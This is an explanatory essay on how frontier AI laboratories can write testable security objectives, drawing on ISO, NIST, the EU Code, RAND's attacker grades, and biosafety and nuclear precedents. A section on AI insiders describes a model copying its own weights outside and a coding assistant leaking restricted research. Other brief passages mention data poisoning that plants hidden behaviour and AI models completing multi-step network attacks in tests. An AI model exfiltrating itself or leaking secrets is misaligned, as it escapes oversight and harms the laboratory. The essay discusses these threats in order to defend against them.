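# Security control objectives for frontier AI laboratories: what a good set contains and how to choose between sets

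## What a control objective is

A control objective is a statement of a security result that an organisation must achieve by means of its own choosing. "No copy of the model weights leaves managed hardware" is a control objective. Encrypting disks, searching bags at the exit and capping the speed of outgoing network links are controls, which are measures that may help achieve it. The distinction comes from ordinary information security. It has become important for frontier AI laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI models, because a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) are files. Anyone who copies the files can run the model, and the laboratory cannot recall the copy.

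A laboratory in search of objectives or controls can already choose among several published sets:

- The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice under the EU's AI Act (the "EU Code"), has an Appendix 4 that lists security objectives for providers of the most advanced models.
- RAND, an American research institute, introduced five security levels in 2024, SL1 to SL5, each for a stronger grade of attacker.
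- Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, drafted controls for the highest of RAND's levels on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that draws on laboratories, data-centre firms and government.
- NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually known as SP 800-53, is the control catalogue of the US standards agency.
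- ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner body the IEC, apply to organisations of every kind.
- The laboratories' own frameworks are documents in which each company sets out the protection it will give its models as they grow more capable.

### Objectives, controls and requirements

ISO's (2018) vocabulary for the 27000 family defines a control objective as a "statement describing what is to be achieved as a result of implementing controls". It defines a control as a measure that modifies risk. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27002, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 27002* (2022) reproduces without changes, widens that definition to include measures that maintain risk. Under the wider definition, a written security policy maintains risk, while compliance with the policy modifies it. Both documents note that a control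 may not have its intended effect. This is the main reason to write objectives, because a laboratory can implement every control on a list and still lose its weights.

A requirement is a statement that an organisation must fulfil to claim conformity. In ISO's drafting convention, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. These verbs show only how binding a statement is, so a requirement can state either a control or an objective. "The laboratory shall encrypt stored weights" requires a control, while "the laboratory shall prevent unauthorised copying of weights" requires a result.

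Organisations can select controls in bulk using baselines and overlays. A baseline is a predefined set of controls that serves the protection needs of some group, according to NIST's *control baseline* glossary entry. (Engineers also use "baseline" in an unrelated sense, for a snapshot of a system's hardware and software.) NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* contains three security baselines, for low-impact, moderate-impact and high-impact systems, and one privacy baseline. An overlay adjusts a baseline for a particular use. A community of users can add, modify or eliminate controls, according to NIST's guidance on overlays, and the result may be stricter or laxer than the baseline, according to its *overlay* glossary entry.

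The SL5 standard is an overlay on SP 800-53. Thiergart and colleagues chose this form because high-security organisations already use the NIST catalogue and could easily adopt the new controls, and because an overlay shows only what differs from existing practice. The draft is therefore not a full list of controls, and Thiergart and colleagues note that SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. NIST is preparing its own overlays, titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems until October 2026). One of the five planned use cases concerns AI developers. NIST has so far released a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, which is a different use case.

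### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security standards sort results under three properties. Confidentiality means that information does not reach unauthorised people, organisations or processes. Integrity means that information stays accurate and complete, and that nobody alters it without authority. Availability means that authorised users can reach and use information on demand. Thiergart and colleagues adopt all three as the security objectives of SL5 and apply them to the protected models, to research and software that would help an adversary build comparable ones, and to the models' inputs and outputs.

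An attack on model weights can violate confidentiality, integrity or availability without violating the other two. A thief who copies the weights violates only confidentiality, and the theft can go unnoticed because the laboratory's own copy still works. A saboteur who alters the weights so that the model misbehaves on a secret cue violates integrity, and needs permission to write to the files as well as read them. Someone who deletes the weights violates availability. Protecting one property can weaken another, since every backup improves availability but adds another copy to guard against theft.

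Security practices for ordinary software do not always suit model weights. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27002, in its guidance on source code, allows a company to give read access broadly to its staff while restricting write access to a privileged few. This is sensible where tampering is the main concern, but an attacker who can only read model weights can already cause most of the loss.

### Why "access shall be restricted" cannot be tested

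The rule "access to model weights shall be restricted" is so vague that it is hard to think of a breach short of posting the weights on a public website. Its wording follows a control in the second edition of ISO/IEC 27001, "Access to program source code shall be restricted" (ISO, 2013). A laboratory where 2,000 employees share one password to the store that holds the weights would comply, since the rest of the world lacks the password. If a thief bought the password from an employee and copied everything, the laboratory could still claim that it followed the rule, because a restriction existed. An auditor who wants to test the rule has to decide how much restriction is enough, and two auditors will decide differently.

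An objective becomes testable once it specifies the asset, the event to prevent or detect, the attacker, the stage of the model's life, the required strength, and the evidence that would show failure. The table applies these elements to the running case. The values are illustrative, and a laboratory would set its own.

| Part | In the original rule | In a rewritten objective |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | "Model weights", with no mention of partial or compressed copies | Every usable copy of one named model's weights, including training checkpoints, backups and compressed versions |
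| Event | "Access", which could mean reading, copying, altering or querying | A copy leaves the laboratory's managed hardware |
| Attacker | None | An outside criminal group that controls the account and laptop of any one employee |
| Stage | None | From the first saved checkpoint until the laboratory publishes or securely deletes the weights |
| Strength | "Restricted", to any degree | No copy gets out, and security staff learn of an attempt within one hour |
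| Evidence of failure | None | A copy turns up on an unregistered device; testers with the same starting access get a dummy file out, or try to and go unnoticed for an hour; the laboratory cannot account for every copy |

Written out in full, the objective is that no usable copy of the weights leaves managed hardware from the first saved checkpoint until publication or secure deletion, even if an outside criminal group controls any one employee's account and laptop. It also requires that security staff learn of any attempt within an hour. The objective does not specify which controls to use. A laboratory might meet it with encryption, limited outgoing bandwidth, a rule that two people must approve every transfer, or some combination.

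The objective needs to state a strength for prevention and another for detection, because either can fail without the other. Each strength has to be stated against a particular kind of attacker, since a defence that stops a thief with one stolen laptop may do nothing against a state intelligence service. A gap in the laboratory's own records counts as evidence of failure because copying leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. If only a proven theft counted, a laboratory with poor records would do better on the test than one with good records.

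An objective with all six parts is testable, but it may still be the wrong objective. A laboratory that names a weak attacker can fully meet its objective and still lose the weights to a stronger attacker. Terms that seem neutral can also hide judgements. For example, "managed hardware" may include thousands of laptops that are registered but easy to steal from.

### How the standards state objectives

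The 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 uses control objectives explicitly. Its Annex A divides security into 14 areas with 114 controls, according to O'Reilly's *ISO27001/ISO27002 A Pocket Guide*, and places each group of controls under an objective. The source-code rule is under the objective "To prevent unauthorized access to systems and applications". The objective for storage media is better because it includes an asset and four distinct events: "To prevent unauthorized disclosure, modification, removal or destruction of information stored on media". The objective for remote work is little more than to keep remote work secure. None of the annex's objectives for access control or asset management includes an attacker or a required strength.

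Under the ISO standard, a company assesses its risks, determines the controls it needs, and then compares them with Annex A to check that it has overlooked nothing. It must justify each inclusion and exclusion in a Statement of Applicability. It must also set its own security objectives, which should be "measurable (if practicable)", and determine how it will evaluate the results. The testable content therefore belongs in the company's own documents, so two companies can conform to the same standard with objectives of very different strength.

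The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27002 instead gives each of its 93 controls its own "purpose", which it explains as the reason for implementing the control. For instance, the purpose of restricting access to information is to ensure authorised access and prevent unauthorised access. Under the control for source code, a company should now manage access "appropriately", which is no easier to test than the earlier wording, "restricted". The purpose is more informative: to prevent the introduction of unauthorised functionality, avoid accidental or malicious changes, and keep valuable intellectual property confidential. Anyone adapting this control to model weights would do well to use the purpose rather than the control sentence, because the purpose separates integrity from confidentiality.

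NIST's catalogue uses a third method, the fill-in parameter, which is a blank in the text of a control that each organisation completes. The control on user accounts, which the compliance vendor Continuum GRC reproduces with sample answers, requires "organization-defined prerequisites and criteria" for joining a group or taking on a role. The vendor's sample answer is a manager's approval plus a check of the person's job role. Another blank specifies who must approve requests for new accounts. For accounts with access to a frontier model's weights, a laboratory could enter two named executives or any team leader, and either answer would fill the blank. Parameters are an improvement on "restricted" because they require an organisation to write down a definite value, which an auditor can check against practice. However, the control text alone cannot establish whether that value is strong enough.

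### Results or measures

Should rules for laboratories state results at all, or should they list the measures to install? The argument for results has five premises.

1. The public needs a result from the laboratory, for instance that nobody steals the weights. Measures matter only as far as they produce it.
2. The measures that produce a given result change as technology changes.
3. Laboratories differ in hardware, buildings and staff, so a measure that works well in one may be useless or impossible in another.
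4. A company that expects assessors to judge it by a list has reason to satisfy each line as cheaply as it can, whether or not the line still helps.
5. Outsiders can tell whether a laboratory has achieved the result.

If all five hold, rules should state results and leave the measures to the laboratory.

The premise about technology has good support. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices*, a brief from an industry association, recommends particular standards for encrypting weights, including version 1.2 or later of TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. If someone breaks version 1.2, that recommendation becomes bad advice, but the objective that nobody reads the weights in transit stays correct. Thiergart and colleagues describe an attack that combines individually authorised operations to carry data out of an AI chip, which current chips have no mechanism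 to prevent. They see promise in a research chip design that verifies the sequence of tasks, and in software that limits the chip to bundles of operations engineers have checked beforehand, which requires no help from the chip's vendor. A rule that prescribed the special chip would have excluded the software remedy. However, lists of measures can also be updated, so their ageing is partly an argument for revising them faster. The chairs who drafted the EU Code recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

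Laboratories differ, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that its own recommendations may not suit all firms in all situations. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27002 has a similar caution. The premise that lists of controls encourage box-ticking is a claim about incentives, and much depends on the assessor, because a lazy one can tick a box marked "objective achieved" just as easily as a box for a specific control.

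The case for prescribing measures starts with the last premise, which is the weakest. Success in security is mostly invisible, because a laboratory that knows of no theft in the past year may be secure or may have failed to notice one. A company can easily claim to have achieved an objective, and it knows far more about its own systems than any regulator does. An auditor can establish in a short visit whether staff log in with a hardware key, but needs a long investigation and then a judgement to decide whether the laboratory "prevents unauthorised access".

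Timing strengthens this case. Stolen weights cannot be recovered, so a rule enforced only after a laboratory fails to achieve the required result is enforced too late. Some protections also take years to obtain. Thiergart and colleagues concentrate their first draft on these, including facility construction and security features in AI chips, because they cannot be added at short notice. A laboratory required only to achieve a result could delay choosing its protections until it could no longer obtain the useful ones in time.

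These objections matter more for some objectives than for others. Testers can rehearse the theft of a dummy file by a criminal group with one stolen laptop and get a meaningful result. They cannot reproduce the attacker in the SL5 standard, an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge and budgets of up to $1 billion, so an assessor has to rely on the design of the defences. The SL5 draft therefore contains many specific measures, such as two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites, and a single building for each weight enclave (the isolated part of the network that holds the only systems with direct access to the weights). But the draft also explains some of these measures by the results they are meant to achieve. For example, it includes a physical cap on outgoing bandwidth so that the weights stay inside even if other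 defences fail. Without that stated reason, an engineer who wanted to raise the cap could not judge how high is too high.

A usable set of control objectives needs to state both the intended results and the specific measures for achieving them. The results provide guidance when circumstances change. The measures give an assessor enough detail to check, which matters most when the attacker is strong and the loss would be permanent.

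### The EU Code's pairing of objective and default measure

Appendix 4 of the EU Code lists 25 objectives, each followed by the word "through" and a default measure marked (a). One objective is "prevention of unauthorised copying of model parameters to unmanaged devices" ("parameters" is the EU Code's word for weights). Its default measure is access management on every device that stores the weights, with alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device.

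A company that signs the EU Code may depart from a default. Under Measure 6.2, signatories that do so "will implement alternative security mitigations that achieve the respective mitigation objectives". Under Measure 7.3, they must also justify the substitute in the model report they give to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such models. A laboratory owes no special explanation for installing the default, but it must argue that any method it uses instead works. This lets laboratories adopt new technology without waiting for a new edition of the EU Code, and a regulator with few staff can concentrate on the departures.

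The pairing is only as good as the objectives, however, and their quality varies. Seven of the 25 call for "prevention" of something. Eight call for "reduction" of a risk by no stated amount, so on a literal reading, a substitute much weaker than the default would still achieve the objective if it reduced the risk a little. The EU Code's recitals support a stricter reading. One refers to alternatives with "equal or superior" outcomes, and another directs signatories to interpret every measure in light of its purpose. But Measure 6.2 itself does not require a substitute to be as strong as the default. In a few pairs, the objective nearly repeats the measure, which leaves signatories little room to substitute. For example, they are to achieve independent external validation through independent external reviews.

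The copying objective covers most of the six parts. It names an asset and an event, and the word "prevention" roughly indicates a strength. The stage comes from Commitment 6, which requires protection until the company publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. The objective has no failure condition, although a separate group of objectives in the appendix covers reviews, tests and detection. It also names no attacker, and this omission has the widest effect. Under Measure 6.1, each signatory writes its own "Security Goal", which specifies the threat actors its defences should withstand. The goal must cover outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and other expected attackers, given the current and likely future capabilities of the company's models. What all 25 objectives require in practice therefore depends on how the laboratory itself describes its attackers.

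## What is protected, and from whom

A laboratory cannot describe its attackers until it knows what they might want. Model weights are the best-known target, but a laboratory holds at least six other assets whose loss would do serious harm.

| Asset | What its loss would mean |
|---|---|
| Model weights | A thief can run the model without the laboratory's restrictions or monitoring |
| Algorithmic insights (techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems) | A rival can build better models of its own, over several generations |
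| Training data | A thief saves the cost of collecting and cleaning it; a saboteur who alters it can plant hidden behaviour in the model |
| Code | A thief gets research techniques in working form; a saboteur can spoil training or open a path to the weights |
| Cryptographic keys | Encrypted weights become readable, and an attacker's software can pass as the laboratory's own |
| Computing capacity | The laboratory cannot train or run its models, or an intruder runs them in its place |
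| Model outputs | A competitor can train an imitation on the model's answers without touching the laboratory's files |

RAND (2024) limited its study to the weights, partly because they combine everything that went into a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief who has the weights pays only the running cost. The weights are also easier to guard than the research behind them, because the files run to terabytes and most uses of a model do not require full read access to them. Training data is a less attractive target for theft, because laboratories take much of it from public sources or buy it from suppliers who also sell to others, so tampering is the greater danger.

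Keys need protection because of the access they give. In the SL5 draft, only software with an approved cryptographic signature may run on the AI chips in a weight enclave, so a thief with the signing key could get hostile software accepted there. Computing capacity also needs protection, because an intruder who controls part of it can use the model without copying it off managed hardware. The laboratory would still meet the copying objective from the previous section, so it needs a separate objective for unauthorized use of the model.

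Outputs are the hardest asset to contain, because a laboratory that sells access to a model gives them to customers. RAND lists two ways to exploit them: training a second model to reproduce the first one's answers (distillation) and working out the first model's weights from its responses (extraction).

The European Commission's code does not require a laboratory to protect a model's weights if the public can download the weights of a more capable model.

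### RAND's five grades of attacker

RAND grades attacks by operational capacity (OC), a scale that combines people, skill, time, money and existing access. Each grade includes the abilities of the grades below it and has a matching security level. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on research know-how, reprints both scales unchanged.

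| Grade | People and time | Budget, up to | Starting position | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | SL1 can likely stop these attempts |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2 can likely stop most of these efforts |
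| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | $1 million | Major infrastructure and no access; or an insider's access | SL3 can likely stop these attackers |
| OC4, standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | SL4 can likely stop most of these operations |
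| OC5, top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of these operations |

The grades describe operations, so one country can run operations at two different grades. According to RAND, the leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of top priorities. A laboratory therefore has to judge how badly a state wants its models as well as how capable the state is.

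The attacker's budget rises tenfold from OC3 to OC4 but a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5, so a laboratory at SL4 may still be far from SL5. RAND groups insiders and outside criminals together in OC3 because stopping either takes a similar investment, although the defences only partly overlap. A laboratory could therefore spend enough for SL3 and stop outside criminals, yet remain vulnerable to a disgruntled senior researcher.

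### How RAND rated the attacks

RAND's 2024 study sorts 38 attack vectors, which are techniques that bring an attacker closer to the model's weights, into nine categories. The techniques include cracking passwords, bribing staff, planting a job candidate and breaking in with weapons. RAND included a technique if it found a real attack that used it, if most of the experts who commented thought the technique was new but likely, or if several experts testified to uses that are not public.

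Experts then helped RAND score each technique from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for each grade of attacker. Each score is an estimate of how likely the technique is to succeed in one operation by an attacker of that grade against an average technology company with only SL1 defences. If the technique is to defeat a particular defence, the score assumes that the company has that defence. Success means real progress towards the weights, even if stealing them takes further steps. The score also accounts for the attacker's willingness to accept the cost and risk.

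RAND used the scores to assign defences to levels, placing those against a technique in the lowest level whose matching attacker scored above 1 for it. For example, if a technique scores 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 3 for OC4, the defences against it first appear in SL4. Eight of the 38 techniques are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. RAND then revised the levels with its experts, partly to add layers of defence in case one fails.

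The scores describe a single attempt, so a low score is only mildly reassuring. A technique with a 5 per cent chance of success has a 40 per cent chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts.

### The objection that the grades are guesses

A critic could call all of this guesswork. The headcounts and budgets are round numbers that don't come from any dataset of attacks. RAND interviewed 32 experts, most of whom commented on only a minority of the techniques. RAND describes the scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not mathematical averages. The experts differed more about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers, and more about espionage and physical intrusion than about ordinary hacking. The 2026 study had 20 participants, who gave each technique a yes-or-no rating that RAND converted to a five-point scale.

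Part of this objection fails because the definitions make no predictions. "Ten professionals with $1 million" is a unit for describing attackers, so it can be inconvenient but not false. It could be false that a certain criminal group is that strong, that a technique is within its reach, or that a set of defences will stop it, but such claims have fair support for OC1 to OC3. Expert opinion converged for these categories, most of the techniques have documented uses, and RAND discarded opinions that a documented attack contradicted.

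The objection is stronger for OC4 and OC5. RAND replies that its estimates for such attackers are more likely to be too low than too high. Most state operations that its national-security experts knew of never became public, and states probably have techniques that outside experts have not discovered. States also reuse tools they have already paid for, so an attack costs them much less than its market price suggests.

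This is a good reason to add a safety margin, but it does not settle how much to spend on it. In the 2026 study, some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed rooms and shielding against stray radio signals were worth the cost, while most experts from the intelligence community thought them essential against states.

### Why an objective must name its attacker

An objective that doesn't specify an attacker still leaves laboratories to guess which attackers it covers. For example, the EU Code's objective of preventing unauthorised copying of weights would be impossible to meet if it covered every possible attacker, since even SL5 can only plausibly be claimed to stop most top-priority operations. A password would be enough if the objective only required stopping at least one attacker. Any useful reading lies between these extremes, but the wording gives no way to choose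 one. Nuclear regulators address this problem with a design basis threat, a written description of the attacker that a facility's protection must be able to defeat.

The EU Code requires every Security Goal to cover at least "non-state external threats". Its glossary defines these as operations comparable to those of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million, starting with major attack infrastructure but no access to the laboratory. The definition is nearly the same as RAND's wording for OC3, except that it leaves out insiders, whom the EU Code defines separately.

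Thiergart and colleagues use OC5 as the attacker for the SL5 standard. OC5 has 100 times as many people as the EU Code's attacker and roughly 1,000 times as much money. The EU Code's ten outsiders are all cybersecurity professionals, whereas OC5's 1,000 people include specialists in human intelligence and physical operations. A well-run company in an ordinary office could therefore meet an objective to prevent copying against the EU attacker, but meeting the same objective against the SL5 attacker would require something closer to an intelligence facility.

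An EU Security Goal covers state attackers only under "other expected threat actors", so the laboratory decides whether to expect them. A laboratory whose models can automate AI research would struggle to justify leaving states out. Thiergart and colleagues argue that states have strong incentives to acquire such models or to keep rivals from having them.

### Why know-how cannot be locked up like a file

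RAND's scale was built for weights and is harder to apply to research know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A thief who obtains such methods can apply them to every later model, but needs chips, data and engineers to do so, or a buyer who has all three. Far more people can use stolen weights immediately.

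The 2026 study lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six are new:

- drawing secrets out of staff in conversation
- recruiting or questioning former employees
- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from inside the premises
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives secrets away

The total happens to equal the original 38 plus six, but other entries also changed, such as the removal of distillation and the addition of leaks through coding assistants. The better evidence that know-how is at greater risk is that participants consistently gave human intelligence the highest priority and judged some routes, including exposed passwords and former employees, feasible even for OC1. A longer list does not show this by itself.

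Weights can be confined because they are large and mostly read by machines. From SL2 upwards, RAND's benchmark requires them to be kept on servers and off laptops, which removes whole categories of attack. An insight is harder to confine because it may be only a few lines long and is useful only if researchers understand it, so it exists in their memories, messages, slides and code. Participants in RAND's workshop pointed out that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A cap on outgoing bandwidth might prevent the theft of terabytes of weights, but not of an insight that fits in a sentence. Outsiders can also infer some insights from a model's behaviour, without any leak.

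These properties make an objective for know-how hard to test. A laboratory can count the copies of a weight file but not the people who remember an idea. If a rival starts to use the same technique, it may have stolen the idea or discovered it independently.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five grades of attacker. Each level adds measures to the corresponding level for weights, because weights can reveal some of the techniques used to develop them. A laboratory may still choose different levels for the two assets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. The study does not settle which insights deserve protection, since some may do more good if laboratories publish them.

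### An AI system as the insider

The EU Code's definition of insider threats explicitly includes AI models, such as a model that copies its own weights to the outside. Thiergart and colleagues also treat misaligned or compromised models as "a distinct form of insider threat". They expect defences against states to cover much of the danger from such models, but their first draft has no measures specific to it.

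An AI insider fits poorly into OC3. The human insider RAND describes has significant access but far less expertise and money than a criminal syndicate. An AI agent may have an employee's access and a professional's hacking skill, and run as hundreds of copies at once. Background checks, interviews and exit procedures have no direct equivalent for an AI agent. But a laboratory can restrict an agent's permissions and record its actions far more closely than it could an employee's.

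A model can also leak secrets without hostile aim. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to a laboratory's code may reveal restricted research to an employee who asks an innocent question. The EU Code's definition covers "hostile operations" and "accidental model leakage", but on a natural reading it does not cover a research technique leaked in this way.

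An objective should describe an AI insider directly instead of relying on a grade such as SL3. The description needs to state which systems the agent can reach, what tools it has, how many copies may run together, and whether the objective also covers accidents. "No AI agent can read restricted research outside its assigned project, whatever its instructions" is testable in a way that "SL3 against AI insiders" is not.

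### Attackers with AI tools

RAND defines each grade by comparison with a number of skilled people, and the comparison becomes ambiguous once attackers use AI. Suppose AI tools let one hacker do the work of ten. If the ten professionals in RAND's definition work without AI, the hacker's operation has risen from OC2 towards OC3, and a laboratory should expect many more OC3 attacks. If the people in the definitions also have the latest tools, the hacker stays in OC2, but OC2 attackers are now more capable than they were in 2024, and the defences listed for SL2 may no longer be enough.

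Defining the levels by what people can do without AI is the better choice, because each level then keeps the same meaning from year to year. A drawback is that a state with 1,000 experts and strong AI tools would exceed OC5, RAND's highest level.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend.

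AISI also tested models on simulated networks. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview also completed a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts. Two years earlier, the best models could barely manage beginner-level tasks, according to AISI, quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

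These results support a prediction in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal by Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report. Nevo expects AI to empower attackers with few resources of their own. The results do not show that OC2 attackers now have OC3 capabilities, because the simulated attacks began after the intruder had gained a foothold and did not involve bribing an employee, tampering with hardware or entering a building. So far, AI has most clearly made the digital part of an operation easier, and that part matters most for outside attackers in the lower grades. A thief could also use a stolen model without safeguards to attack another laboratory.

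RAND's scores describe feasibility in 2024, and its workshop on insights took place in May 2025, so both predate these measurements. A laboratory that adopts a grade should record the date of its threat assessment and the AI tools it assumes the attacker has, and review both often. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete for an attacker doubles every 4.7 months, it would grow about 34-fold over the two-year review cycle that the EU Code's chairs suggested.

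## What biological and nuclear containment can teach

Governments have spent decades deciding how much protection dangerous materials need. For pathogens, they grade laboratory work by the harm an accident could do. For nuclear material, they also describe the attacker the operator must defeat. Both methods are relevant to AI laboratories, which can lose control of a model by mistake or through theft.

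### The four biosafety levels

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health describe four biosafety levels (BSL) in *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (sixth edition, 2020), an advisory manual. The level depends on how easily a microbe infects people, how readily it spreads, how severe a disease it causes, and what the laboratory plans to do with it. Each level includes the precautions of the levels below it.

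| Level | Typical microbes | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Not known to consistently cause disease in healthy adults | Hand-washing, a ban on food and drink, work on an open bench |
| BSL-2 | Cause human disease of moderate hazard, such as salmonella | Training on the specific microbe; limits on entry during work; a ventilated safety cabinet for steps that may splash or create airborne droplets |
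| BSL-3 | Can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled, such as tuberculosis bacteria | A cabinet or other enclosure for all open work with live material; two sets of self-closing doors; air that flows inwards |
| BSL-4 | Cause life-threatening disease, often with no vaccine or treatment, such as the Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets, or full-body suits with their own air supply; a separate building or isolated zone; a shower on the way out; decontamination of all waste |

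The same microbe can need different biosafety levels for different work. The manual recommends BSL-2 for small diagnostic cultures of anthrax bacteria, but BSL-3 for large quantities or for work that could make them airborne. An AI laboratory could likewise set one security level for encrypted weights in storage and a higher one for weights that engineers are using in a training run.

The manual divides physical protection into primary and secondary barriers. Primary barriers are the equipment closest to the microbe, such as safety cabinets, sealed centrifuge cups and gloves, which protect the people in the room. Secondary barriers are features of the building, such as airlocks, exhaust filters and waste treatment, which protect everyone outside if something gets past the equipment. If a worker spills a culture outside the cabinet, the building's inward airflow should still keep it in the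 laboratory.

Two barriers are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. A biosafety cabinet may fail because of poor technique and a ventilation system because of a broken fan, and the two rarely happen at once. Encryption and a limit on outgoing traffic do not give an AI laboratory two independent barriers if one administrator's account can switch off both, because a thief who controls that account can remove them together.

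Biosafety levels don't specify an attacker, because they are meant to prevent accidents. The manual covers pathogen theft in a separate chapter on biosecurity. An AI scale copied from the biosafety levels alone would therefore not specify an attacker either, and that is one of the main parts of a testable objective against theft.

### The WHO's risk assessment

The World Health Organization (WHO) moved away from fixed levels in the fourth edition of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2020). The previous edition sorted microbes into four risk groups and laboratories into four biosafety levels. Many readers assumed the two scales matched, so that a microbe in risk group 3 automatically needed a level 3 laboratory.

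Under the fourth edition, a laboratory first gathers information about the microbe, the procedure, the equipment and the staff. It estimates how likely an exposure or release is and how serious the consequences would be. It then decides how much risk is acceptable, chooses measures that reduce the risk to that level, and reviews them as circumstances change. The WHO sorts the measures into core requirements, heightened control measures and maximum containment measures, and expects the core requirements to be enough for most diagnostic work.

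A technician who examines a sputum smear for tuberculosis under a microscope creates few airborne droplets and can work on a well-ventilated open bench, but one who grows and handles large cultures of the same bacteria needs much stronger containment. A rule based on the microbe alone would either forbid the microscope work in most clinics or permit the culture work in unsuitable rooms. The WHO also worries about laboratories that buy elaborate engineering they cannot maintain.

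The drawback is that the level of protection depends on the assessor's judgment. WHO assessors can draw on long records of how people caught each disease, but AI laboratories have only a few years of experience with models that could do serious harm. Competing companies also have a strong commercial reason to rate their own risks as low. Fixed minimum levels therefore suit frontier AI better than risk assessment alone, provided that each laboratory still assesses its own risks and adds protection where the minimum is too weak. Some harmless work will get more protection than it needs.

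### Nuclear security starts with the attacker

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets out its approach in *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011). The state assesses who might try to steal material or sabotage a facility. For the most dangerous materials and facilities, the state uses this assessment to write a design basis threat, which describes the attackers' numbers, weapons, tools, skills and intentions, and any help they might get from insiders. The operator designs its protection to defeat that threat, and evaluators test the protection against it.

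The state decides which attackers a nuclear operator must defend against, so the operator cannot save money by dismissing a strong attacker as unlikely. A laboratory that writes its own Security Goal under the EU Code can do this, as long as the goal meets the Code's minimum.

A design basis threat also limits what the operator must do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's threat for power plants includes a violent assault by several groups, an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. But the commission does not require plant owners to build defences specifically against an attack by an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government. A private laboratory that aims for SL5 is trying to defend against the kind of attacker that US law leaves to the government for power plants. If governments want laboratories to withstand the most capable states, the nuclear precedent suggests that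 they should do part of the work themselves.

The IAEA grades protection against theft by what a thief could do with the material. Unirradiated material belongs in Category I, the strictest, if there are at least 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium enriched to at least 20 per cent. Smaller amounts go into Categories II and III. Operators may keep Category III material in an area with limited access, but Category II material needs a fenced and monitored protected area, and Category I material needs an inner area within that one. The IAEA grades protection against sabotage separately, by the radiation harm that could follow, because material that is useless for a bomb can still contaminate a town. AI laboratories also need to grade theft and sabotage separately. An old model may be worth little to a thief, but an attacker who secretly alters it could do great damage if hospitals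 or banks still use it.

### Detect, delay, respond

Nuclear sites combine sensors, obstacles and guards, and the order in which an intruder meets them matters. An obstacle that the intruder passes before being detected gives the guards no extra time to respond. An alarm counts as detection only once somebody has established its cause.

Mary Lynn Garcia, a security engineer at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, explains the calculation in *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2001). Suppose thieves at the outer fence need 12 minutes to reach the material, and guards arrive 8 minutes after an alarm. A sensor at the fence gives the guards enough time, but one on the vault door, where the thieves have 3 minutes of work left, is too late. Only sensors that the thieves encounter at least 8 minutes before they would reach the material add to the chance of interrupting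 them.

If two independent sensors meet this condition and detect an intruder with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the chance that both miss is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05, so the chance of a timely alarm is 0.95. If the guards win the confrontation 80 per cent of the time, the system works with probability 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. Improving the vault-door sensor would not change this figure.

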